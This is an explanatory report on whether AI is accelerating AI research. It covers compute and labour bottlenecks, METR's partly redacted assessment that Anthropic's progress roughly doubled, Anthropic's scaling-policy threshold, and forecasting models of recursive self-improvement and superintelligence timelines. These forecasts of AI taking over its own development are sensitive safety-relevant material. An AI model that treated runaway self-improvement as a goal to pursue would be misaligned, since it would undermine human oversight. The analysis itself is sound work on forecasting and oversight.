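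Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier version allows for small experiments, but it assumes that the smallest useful size stays a fixed fraction of the frontier. If that fraction is a thousandth and frontier models grow a hundredfold, the small experiments have to grow a hundredfold too. The constraint would loosen if researchers, human or artificial, learned to extrapolate from experiments at a smaller fraction of frontier size. The success of small experiments today does not settle which version is right, because experiments of the same size may become less informative as models grow.

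### Getting more from each GPU-hour

Forethought interviewed five researchers in 2024. Most saw compute as the main constraint, but they also suggested many ways to get more from the same chips. Coding agents were not yet much use, so their views are informed guesses from that time, but later evidence is relevant to several of them.

Interviewees disagreed most about the gains from better design. One thought they would be large because AI researchers could read the entire literature and share ideas across the whole field. Another thought past experiments give little guidance about what to try next. TasteVal's results support the prediction of large gains, at least on small problems, since Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best expert.

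Avoiding bugs would help reinforcement learning more than other areas because, according to the interviews, its experiments tend to have more of them. At most, this would save the compute that bugs now waste, which is relatively little on large runs.

Early stopping has more potential. AI researchers could watch every run continuously and cancel those that are clearly failing. Suppose half of a lab's experiments are hopeless and someone could identify them after a third of their running time. Cancelling them at that point would save a third of the lab's GPU-hours, enough to run 150 experiments instead of 100. The models in TasteVal rarely cancelled a run, so a lab could not yet rely on them to do this unprompted.

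Smaller runs were already standard practice in 2024. The interviewees thought that a lab with abundant labour could do many more of them, and could choose the size of each more carefully to learn as much as possible from it. One interviewee said that some techniques can fail at small scale and succeed at large scale, and gave the example of generative adversarial networks, in which one network is trained to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones.

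Labs could also shift towards work that uses little compute. One interviewee mentioned writing better prompts and building better software around a finished model. Another example was fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further for a particular purpose. A lack of talented people limited fine-tuning more than a lack of chips did, so a lab with plenty of AI labour could produce many more specialised models.

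One interviewee expected little from better management of the chips, saying that labs had already optimised their GPU use heavily, especially for large experiments. Another saw more room for improvement in how companies organise people, because teams sometimes pursue doubtful projects and executives can slow the flow of information. But this interviewee suspected that most progress comes from a few exceptional experiments that would go ahead anyway.

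Once a lab has removed the bugs and cancels hopeless runs promptly, more labour on these tasks saves no further compute. Choosing better experiments and predicting the results of large experiments from small ones leave more room for improvement, but both require research taste as well as coding.

### Why labs have not simply hired more engineers

A sensible company stops hiring engineers when another one would add less than they cost, which happens well before additional engineers become useless. Suppose an engineer would cost $1 million a year and add $900,000 worth of research. The company won't hire them, but it would pay $50,000 for an agent that does the same work. The sceptics' argument that rich companies would already have hired enough programmers wrongly assumes that companies keep hiring until additional engineers are useless.

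AI companies have hired very quickly. Ho and Whitfill's estimates, based on data from late 2022 to 2025, imply that OpenAI's staff grew by a factor of 2.3 each year and its spending on compute by a factor of 3.7. Some of the new staff work on products or sales, but the companies have expanded their research teams too, which they would be unlikely to do if they had no use for more research labour. New engineers also take time to find and train, and they add to the work of coordination.

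Research spending gives a rough idea of how much labour still matters. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute accounts for about two-thirds of it and labour for the other third. Under standard economic assumptions, 1% more labour then adds about a third of a percent to research output. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1, 2.5 times the labour makes research 2.5^(1/3), or about 1.36, times as fast.

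The sceptics have a better case if labour and compute only work in fixed proportions. A well-run company would then buy exactly as much of each as it needed, and free coding would give it more labour than its chips could support. It would hire much as it would if substitution were easy, so its hiring is not evidence either way. Even with fixed proportions, the company could spend what it saved on wages on chips. If agents did all the work of people at negligible cost, the third of the budget that had gone to wages would buy 50% more compute and make research up to 1.5 times as fast.

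### How quickly compute is growing

Most of these calculations hold compute fixed, but real labs get more of it every year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

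Capacity for running AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing power rose 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Newer chips have faster memory and better connections, which help agents process long documents and conversations. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives a range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the 4.6-fold estimate and reports that Epoch AI expects growth to slow. Nvidia's last change of chip generation increased each chip's capacity for agents about eightfold, and the next should increase it about 2.2-fold. For now, AI labour is growing faster than the compute for experiments, so the elasticity of substitution between them matters more.

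The leading labs' compute has grown faster than the industry's. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). About half of it went to research and training in 2025, a smaller share than the year before, so compute for those uses grew more slowly than the total. Spending on compute has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

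A lab's computing power cannot grow faster than the world's total forever, so its growth must eventually slow to the pace at which the industry makes chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If a lab with a tenth of the world's compute quadrupled its computing power every year while the world's total grew 2.6-fold a year, it would have more than a third of the total after three years.

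With more chips, a lab can go from being short of compute to being short of labour, which coding agents can provide. But if the smaller hypothetical lab's compute triples while each experiment also has to become three times as large to keep up with the frontier, the lab can still run only 100 experiments a month, even with coding agents.

### A ceiling on speed and an end to progress

People often say that compute will "bottleneck" AI progress without specifying whether progress will stop or only stop getting faster. An elasticity below 1 limits the pace of progress, but a lab that reaches the limit keeps progressing at that higher pace. The limit can also be very high. Forethought calculates that it is a roughly 30-fold speedup for an elasticity of about 0.83.

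A ceiling makes it harder for the acceleration to sustain itself. Ho and Whitfill describe the feedback with r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each improvement supplies enough additional AI labour to make the next one come sooner. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9, with wide uncertainty.

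Those estimates assume that AI labour can do the whole job of research. For the case where compute is fixed and accounts for two-thirds of research output, Ho and Whitfill divide r by three, which gives 0.4 to 0.63. Agents would still speed up research, but each round of improvement would add less speed than the one before. A lab could therefore work at twice its old pace for years without an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway acceleration.

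Better software might loosen the limit by letting each experiment use less compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* notes that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. Whitfill and Wu reply, in effect, that this does not help if experiments have to grow along with frontier models. When an algorithm halves the compute needed for a given result, the lab can train a better model with its full compute budget, and testing ideas for that model takes as many GPU-hours as before. The lab can run more experiments only if it gives up some of the increase in the size of its final models.

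The growth of compute matters even to a lab with unlimited AI labour. Algorithms improved while the compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues think that much of the improvement depended on that growth. If the supply of chips grows more slowly, some of the additional AI labour will be needed just to maintain the past rate of progress.

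## METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the closest look so far at whether AI is speeding up a developer's progress. It compared Anthropic's progress before and after the company came to rely on AI, whereas calculations based on labour and compute can only estimate how much faster AI might make a lab. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence.

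### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their combined effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR relies on donations and took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's summary of the data it saw. The data included headcounts, spending on agents, training compute, training efficiency, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, though not on the most sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld data METR had asked for. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring AI's effect on research collected data, did some of the analysis and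 commented on the rest. Their help must have prevented many misunderstandings, but it also gave the company some influence over how METR interpreted the data.

The unreleased models mattered a good deal. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October.

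In return for this access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that this had happened and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. METR says that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

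Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that details of what is driving the speedup are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable worry, but readers could use the same details to check whether METR is right about the cause.

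### How METR got a figure of 1.9

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the new rate at about 29 points a year, which implies an old rate of about 15. On this measure, Anthropic made about as much progress in the year to October 2026 as in the two years before.

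METR's estimate depends partly on the unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR's includes newer models. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

METR also repeated the analysis with other reasonable choices of method and data. Most versions gave a figure near two, and the full range was 1.1 to 2.9. METR based its overall judgement on this analysis, the interviews and the redacted evidence. It thinks Anthropic is progressing on "well-specified tasks" (those a computer can grade) at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

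*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) mentions disagreements among METR's staff, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the judgement of "about twice" to most of the people who worked on the assessment.

### Why METR credits AI

METR is confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more compute than it did a year ago, but its compute was already growing before October 2025, and the earlier trend includes the effect of that growth. Compute could explain the acceleration only if it had started growing faster. METR had the company's training compute figures, so it could compare the two periods directly.

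This finding covers only training compute. More chips for experiments could also speed up research, and at OpenAI the number of experiments and the supply of chips rose together.

According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR doubts that they explain why it has lasted. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other causes played a larger role in late 2025. It calls this figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it. The published support is that the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours on its own, that staff say AI has sped up their work, and that Claude's share of the research has grown.

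The 80% is AI's share of the increase in speed, not of all Anthropic's progress. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and AI accounts for 80% of that, or 0.72. Without AI, the rate would be 1.18. Anthropic's progress multiplier, meaning how many times faster its models improve than they would without AI's help in research, is 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. The table shows the same calculation for other values.

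| Progress compared with the old rate | Progress multiplier if AI caused half the increase | Progress multiplier if AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.13 | 1.23 |
| 1.4 times | 1.17 | 1.30 |
| 1.9 times | 1.31 | 1.61 |
| 3 times | 1.50 | 2.14 |

These multipliers are slightly too low because they exclude any contribution AI made to progress before October 2025. Even so, a doubling of the pace does not show that AI caused the whole increase.

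Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had given about half that figure for Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company. METR's first trial had also shown that such self-reports can be unreliable.

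### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra thinks the staff's answers may not be far off. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she estimates the labour uplift that the doubling would require.

A model's capabilities depend on how much compute goes into training it and on how efficiently the training methods use that compute. If progress speeds up while compute keeps growing at the same rate, better methods must account for the whole speedup. Suppose compute and methods each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. For total progress to double from two units to four while compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. If methods used to contribute two-thirds of the progress, they must improve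 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speedup comes from AI.

Finding better methods takes both labour and experiment compute. Cotra gives them equal weight in the Cobb-Douglas form, so the pace rises with the square root of labour. Improving methods two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so a lab needs ever more labour to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly guesses that researchers now need an uplift of about 10, though she says the figure could be much higher or lower.

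This is hard to reconcile with the estimates from the first half of 2026. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift at Anthropic in the second quarter was about 2.5. By Cotra's formula, that would make methods improve about 1.6 times as fast. If methods contribute half of all progress, models would then improve only 1.3 times as fast, which is at the bottom of METR's range. The uplift may have risen steeply by October, or AI may have caused less of the doubling than METR thinks.

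Cotra's formula leaves out the possibility that AI saves compute as well as labour. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments so well that it made compute go 2.3 times as far as the best expert could. If Anthropic got the same benefit from all its experiment compute, methods could improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast with a labour uplift of only 2.7 to 3.9. The TasteVal result came from one GPU, though, and may not carry over to a company with a vast number of them. But the less AI helps choose experiments, the larger and less plausible the labour uplift needed to explain the doubling.

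### Choosing experiments and running out of chips

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by contributing on its own, though METR saw some signs that autonomous work will soon matter more. People still make the most important contributions to training. If METR's main estimate is right, a lab can greatly speed up its research without automating those contributions.

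One researcher's account suggests how. Rodriguez reports this person as saying that staff were finding very promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Nobody needs to know in advance which idea is best, and Claude doesn't have to think of any of them. This is the original argument for acceleration in its simplest form: when coding takes little effort, researchers can make up for imperfect choices by trying more ideas. It works as long as each test also takes little compute.

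METR saw no evidence that a shortage of training compute, experiment compute, data or algorithmic improvements would be a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months. It is not confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't tell how close experiment compute came to being a bottleneck.

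The finding is also consistent with Anthropic having no chips to spare. Its experiments could already be using every GPU-hour while its researchers learn more from each one, as in the smaller of the two invented labs. METR's result does count against the stronger claim that a shortage of chips keeps AI from speeding up research at all, but only if Anthropic's computing power for experiments didn't grow unusually fast in the same year.

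### A jump or a steeper slope

A benchmark index is an awkward way to measure a rate of progress, because saying that one slope is twice another makes sense only if a point represents the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Measurements are also poorest at the top. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, notes that most benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes its score less certain. The choice of benchmarks can make a model look better or worse than it is, and few tests and models link Anthropic's internal results to public ones.

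The index also covers work that is easy to grade, and METR acknowledges that messier work may not have sped up as much. OpenAI's records of real research tasks give some reason to suspect that it hasn't. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released similarly detailed data. However, the index can also miss progress. Improvement in its mathematics scores has not sped up much, even though AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

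The philosopher Toby Ord disagrees with METR's interpretation of the trend line. Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. dprkay, who redrew METR's graph in several ways, found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the old one also fits the data well.

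Suppose Anthropic used to gain 15 points a year and gained 29 in the latest year. If 8 of those came from a one-off jump, the other 21 are 1.4 times the old rate. If the jump was worth only 4.5 points, the remaining 24.5 are about 1.63 times the old rate. With so few models, it is hard to tell these cases apart. Mythos Preview was nearly six points above the old trend, but Claude Opus 4.7, released soon after, was only about one point above it. This fits a jump better than a general acceleration, at least in the spring.

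The three unreleased models are the main evidence that the faster pace continued after Mythos, but they may not be fully independent of one another or of public models. dprkay noticed that two of the unreleased points share dates with public models and suspects that they are versions of the same models at different stages of training. On the other hand, it would be unfair to remove a jump from the recent period without also removing any earlier jumps from the old one, which would lower the old rate and raise the ratio again.

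Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the index was the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish, not the main reason for its conclusion. METR says that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a good reason not to treat 1.4 as a refutation, but it doesn't help outsiders decide between 1.4 and 1.9.

### What else changed in late 2025

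Another criticism accepts the steeper slope but questions its cause. Over 2024 and 2025, AI companies began to use much more reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the first of these reasoning models appeared. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused that speedup. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Since improvement has sped up once at each company, by a similar factor, nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speedup should need a new explanation.

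Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this idea some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and traced it to reasoning models. In April, Anthropic credited its faster progress to advances by human researchers. Even if other causes mattered in late 2025, as METR believes, AI could have become the main cause later.

However, Nostalgebraist's comparison weakens METR's argument that a breakthrough probably couldn't explain why Anthropic's faster pace has lasted. OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, with a roughly constant slope after 2024, and a new training method can keep producing gains for years as a company scales it up. A second increase in Anthropic's pace as its agents improve would be a better sign of AI's influence. Rodriguez reports that METR thinks the acceleration itself may be growing, but a year of scores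 is too little to show this clearly.

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. It offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been slower, or have looked slower than it was, so that part of the recent gain is catching up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the comparison with them understates its gain. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

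A doubled pace at one company doesn't show that the whole industry has sped up as much. OpenAI's researchers also use coding agents heavily, yet its version of the index has risen only slightly faster than Epoch AI's index for the whole industry. If agents doubled the pace wherever people used them, one might expect a larger gap. But the two companies' indices use different benchmarks, and OpenAI's growth rate is weak evidence about acceleration without an earlier rate to compare it with. An assessment of OpenAI with the same kind of access would be the best test of whether METR found an effect of AI or something particular to Anthropic.

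### Anthropic's own threshold

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters in practice to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra divides this threshold into two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI, rather than compute or some other input, is responsible. Once its models cross the threshold, the company plans to have much stronger protection against theft and to monitor its own AI development closely.

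In August 2026 Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall speedup had exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

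METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the main assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR considers it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in the documents for its planned public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment and concluded that Anthropic had already met it. The second condition is easy to satisfy, since it requires only that AI be a plausible cause. The first is less clearly met than Cotra's conclusion suggests, because METR's interval includes values well below two and its baseline may be too slow. METR says that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, whereas the policy calls for a comparison with the fastest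 sustained rate.

McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised a report within weeks on Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and where it stood against the policy. Rodriguez reports that in a later version of the share-sale documents, Anthropic says that it has crossed the threshold, citing both its current pace and what it expects from its next models, and that it is evaluating the implications.

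## How a forecasting model combines coding, taste and compute

METR's assessment describes how fast Anthropic is improving its models now. To predict what happens next, a forecaster has to estimate how much further coding agents can speed up research, how quickly AI will learn to choose experiments, and how much a shortage of compute will slow research. The AI Futures Model represents each estimate as a number that anyone can change to see how the predicted dates move. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner built it at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over its own development.

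*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says that only some of its settings rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

### From code to better models

In the model, coding labour and experiment compute produce experiments, and research taste determines how much the lab gains from each one. Experiments and taste together set how quickly the lab's software (its algorithms, data and training methods) improves. Better software and more training compute produce a more capable AI system, which supplies more coding labour and better taste.

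The forecasting model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over more and more of the coding until it becomes an Automated Coder, a system that can replace a company's whole coding staff. In the second, its research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher. It is then a Superhuman AI Researcher, and human researchers are no longer needed. In the third, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence or runs short of compute. During this stage it may become a superintelligence, meaning that at virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional.

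Coding matters most in the first stage. After that, further improvements in coding help less and less because compute for experiments is scarce, and faster progress has to come mainly from better taste or more compute. Lifland expects labs with vast amounts of AI labour to get around this shortage by moving to research that needs less compute, a shift the model omits.

### A fivefold rise in coding labour

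Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research contains a short formula that he describes as basically a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, with somewhat different constants. With a factor T added for the value of each experiment, it reads:

research speed = T × L^0.55 × C^0.45

overall pace = 2/3 × research speed + 1/3

L is labour, C is experiment compute, and all three inputs start at 1. The second line reflects Greenblatt's estimate that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from larger training runs. AI labour speeds up only the algorithmic progress.

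If coding labour rises fivefold while taste and compute stay the same, research speed rises by a factor of 5^0.55, or 2.42, and the overall pace of progress rises by a factor of 1.95.

The next case adds an improvement in taste. In TasteVal, the best model needed less than half the compute of the best human expert, a multiplier of 2.3. If a whole lab gained as much, C would in effect rise to 2.3. Since 2.3^0.45 is 1.45, a T of 1.5 is a reasonable value to try. Research speed then reaches 3.63 and the overall pace 2.76.

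The result also depends on how well labour can replace compute. The table shows the result recalculated with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and with complete compute saturation.

| How labour and compute combine | Experiments after a fivefold rise in coding | Overall pace, taste unchanged | Overall pace, taste 1.5 times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's formula | 2.42 | 1.95 | 2.76 |
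| Elasticity of 0.5, equal weights | 1.67 | 1.44 | 2.00 |
| Compute already full | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Coding agents fail to speed up research only when the lab's compute is already fully used and its taste in experiments stays the same. An elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between labour and compute caps how much extra labour can contribute, but the lab still doubles its pace if taste improves by half.

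Greenblatt's exponent describes people who do everything faster, including thinking and meetings, so it exaggerates the effect of faster coding alone. The figures also describe the pace just after the change. As researchers use up the easier ideas, they need more effort to maintain that pace.

### How much labour uplift doubles the pace

In April 2026 Anthropic had to judge how close it was to doubling its pace of progress, the threshold in its own safety policy. Its staff had estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research quotes the company as saying that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain "roughly an order of magnitude larger", or about 40-fold.

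Greenblatt's formula gives a much lower figure. Research must run 2.5 times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double, which takes 5.3 times the labour. By his understanding, the AI Futures Model would require about 8 times the labour. He calculates that a true fourfold uplift would make progress 1.75 times as fast. With 40 times the labour, his formula makes progress 5.4 times as fast, but he trusts it only for increases below about 30-fold.

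Assumptions about the exponent on labour and the share of progress that comes from algorithms can account for nearly all of the gap. Greenblatt considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows the labour uplift needed to double the pace.

| Exponent on labour | Algorithms supply two-thirds of progress | Algorithms supply half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.55 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
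| 0.3 | 21 | 39 |

Changing only the share of progress from algorithms moves Greenblatt's figure most of the way to 8. Also lowering the exponent to 0.3 produces almost exactly Anthropic's 40. Anthropic did not publish its calculation, so outsiders can't tell whether it made these assumptions. An exponent of 0.3 means that doubling everyone's speed would make research only 1.23 times as fast, so a company that believed this would have to see compute as a very severe constraint.

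The two sides may also have meant different things by uplift. Greenblatt allows that Anthropic may have meant only that progress would double when its loosely worded survey reached 40. Later evidence counts against that claim too, because the average answer in Anthropic's staff polls was only about 12 by the time METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. METR also didn't attribute all of the increase to AI.

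### When better taste is enough

The AI Futures Model can produce a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in taste alone make each doubling of AI capabilities take less time than the last, without better coding or more chips. This happens if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

For example, suppose each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research effort as the one before. If taste becomes 1.6 times as good with each doubling, the next doubling takes about 6% less time (1.5/1.6 ≈ 0.94). If taste becomes only 1.4 times as good, the next doubling takes about 7% more time. A small difference in how quickly taste improves therefore determines whether progress keeps accelerating or gradually slows.

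Before TasteVal, forecasters had to guess this rate. Jaffe and Sherburn compared their compute multiplier with models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that the multiplier had doubled with every 4.6 points since December 2025. Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026 imply a doubling about every 8 points. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their figure into the AI Futures Model and ran the model 10,000 times, the forecasts changed a great deal.

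| Result | Kokotajlo's settings | With the TasteVal trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date for superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The median moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts", because they assume that the trend will continue and hold for large experiments run in parallel on many chips. They also assume that skills TasteVal does not measure, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve just as quickly.

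The 95% interval for the measured rate is 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes Kokotajlo's original setting of 8. TasteVal's results suggest that taste improves faster than he assumed, but they don't rule out his setting, so the change from 51% to 88% is less certain than it looks.

The substitution also treats doubling the compute multiplier as doubling the value of each experiment. In Greenblatt's formula these differ, because doubling C raises research speed by a factor of only 2^0.45, or about 1.37. They become the same if chips alone limit how many experiments a lab can run. That may be roughly true after AI has automated all coding, which is when a taste-only singularity would occur, but it is a poor description of a lab that still needs people.

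Lifland and Kokotajlo, who worked on the model, had already seen some of Jaffe and Sherburn's preliminary results in August and responded more cautiously. Lifland raised his setting for how quickly taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, and Kokotajlo left his at 3.

### The returns-to-effort test

A simpler test excludes taste and uses only r, the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, progress speeds up. Chan and colleagues explain that progress continues at the same rate if r is exactly 1 and fades if r is below 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 suggest that r is above 1.

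Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last. But when software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If AI does all the research and twice as many researchers finish the work twice as fast, the next doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long.

In the last column of the table, compute is fixed and accounts for two-thirds of research output, so doubling the AI workforce multiplies research speed by only 2^(1/3), or about 1.26.

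| r | Effort for the next doubling | Time for the next doubling if labour does everything | Time if compute is fixed and counts for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.00 times the last | 1.00 times the last | 1.59 times the last |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 1.41 |
| 1.9 | 1.44 | 0.72 | 1.14 |

The same estimates of r imply acceleration in one column and slowing in the other. An r above 1 implies self-accelerating progress only if AI has automated all of AI research and compute does not limit progress.

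Even then, whether r is 1.2 or 1.9 matters a lot. In this simple version, the pace becomes ten times as fast after about 7 doublings of efficiency (a roughly 130-fold gain) if r is 1.9, but only after about 20 (a roughly million-fold gain) if r is 1.2. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed within the estimated range and nothing else got in the way, the pace could increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

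Labs have not automated all their research, so a test that allows for partial automation is more useful now. Cunningham and colleagues provide one in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and Jaffe and Sherburn combine it with their own results. For AI's contribution alone to keep algorithms improving, research effort has to grow by about 17% for every point models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from the uplift companies report that this effort grows by only about 9%, but they leave out research taste.

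If the TasteVal trend holds in real labs, better taste makes experiment compute another 16% more effective with each point. Jaffe and Sherburn find that this would be enough for self-sustaining progress across most of the range of returns to better AI researchers that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. Their finding assumes that AI directs every experiment and that no research money goes to people.

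If a third of research spending still goes to people, the acceleration sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and only if experiments take no more than about 30% of spending. Real companies probably spend more than that on experiments. Ho and Whitfill's rough guess was that labour takes a third of research spending and compute takes the rest, much of it for experiments. By this test, better taste can speed up a lab that still depends on people, but the speedup does not yet sustain itself.

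### How the forecasts moved in 2026

When the model came out in December 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was late 2029. Lifland's settings gave late 2030, but he set his own forecast more than a year later than that to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. Both brought their dates forward in April. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's new median as mid-2028 and Lifland's as mid-2030.

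The forecasts changed partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than either forecaster had assumed, and partly because of a judgement call. Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Nobody has a good way to measure the right threshold, which is a serious weakness because the forecast depends on it.

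In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore gave most weight to another measure, coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. They published a simple version of the method, which assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

uplift after t months = 1 + (u − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Kokotajlo's median values were 2 for today's uplift (u), 5 months for the doubling time (d), and 20 for the uplift at which an Automated Coder arrives. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028. If today's uplift is only 1.5, the date is five months later. If the doubling time is 8 months, it is more than a year later. The forecast depends more on how fast uplift grows than on its current level, though the evidence for that growth comes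 largely from staff surveys.

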